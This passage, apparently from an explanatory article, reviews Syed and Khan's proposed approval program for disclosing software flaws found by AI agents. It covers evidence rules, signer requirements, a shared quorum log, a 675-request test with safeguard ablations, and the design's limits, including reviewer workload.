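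where ¬ means "not". The flaw must show up in the vulnerable version (V*ⱼ*), but not in a harmless comparison (N*ⱼ*) or in the fixed version (F*ⱼ*). For libtile, the malicious image must trigger the bad write, an ordinary image must not, and the malicious image must do nothing to the patched library. Two AI agents at the same company don't count as independent checkers.

The evidence and approval needed depend on the type of disclosure. A private report to the maintainers needs credible evidence and one responsible reviewer, and can be sent before there is a patch. A public advisory needs stronger evidence and several designated signers. In an emergency, one person on call can approve a short warning with defensive advice and few technical details.

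The participating organisations can also keep a shared log of events that leaves out the sensitive evidence. If four computers hold copies, three must agree on each entry. Any two groups of three share at least two computers, so if only one computer is faulty or dishonest, at least one honest computer is in both groups and won't approve conflicting histories. The log shows that somebody approved a disclosure, but not that the flaw is real.

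Syed and Khan tested the program on 675 invented requests, 25 copies each of 27 types. One type was valid, and each of the others contained a single deliberate error, such as an expired approval or a substituted recipient. The program accepted all 25 valid requests and rejected the other 650. When they removed one safeguard at a time, the program accepted between 25 and 75 invalid requests.

The 675 correct decisions are less impressive than they sound, because the copies differed only in the identities involved, which makes this closer to 27 tests. The researchers also wrote both the rules and the violations. Removing a safeguard let through one to three types of request, as expected. The test shows that the program follows its rules. It involved no AI model, real flaw or busy human reviewer, and Syed and Khan say it doesn't establish that the program speeds up disclosure, reduces attacks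 or increases maintainers' trust.

They also describe how the PHP2Shell case would look in their system. Some of their points are useful whoever runs the process. For example, an attack that works on one PHP set-up may not work on another, and installing the patch doesn't prove that the old process has stopped running. But they don't claim that the system would have prevented the early attacks, and it probably wouldn't have prevented the other failures. It could have stopped Calif's mistaken video only if the video had gone through the approval program, and people can post videos without it. Chainguard had received the patch legitimately and could publish it from its own computers.

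The system would also create more work for the people who are already short of time. Every change to the evidence, the text or the recipients needs a new approval, and Syed and Khan acknowledge that reviewers may become overloaded. They propose a trial with real organisations to measure the extra effort. The trial would first have to settle who the "designated human signers" are, which their design leaves to policy. If the AI company appoints all of them, it will make every decision, and the records will show this clearly.
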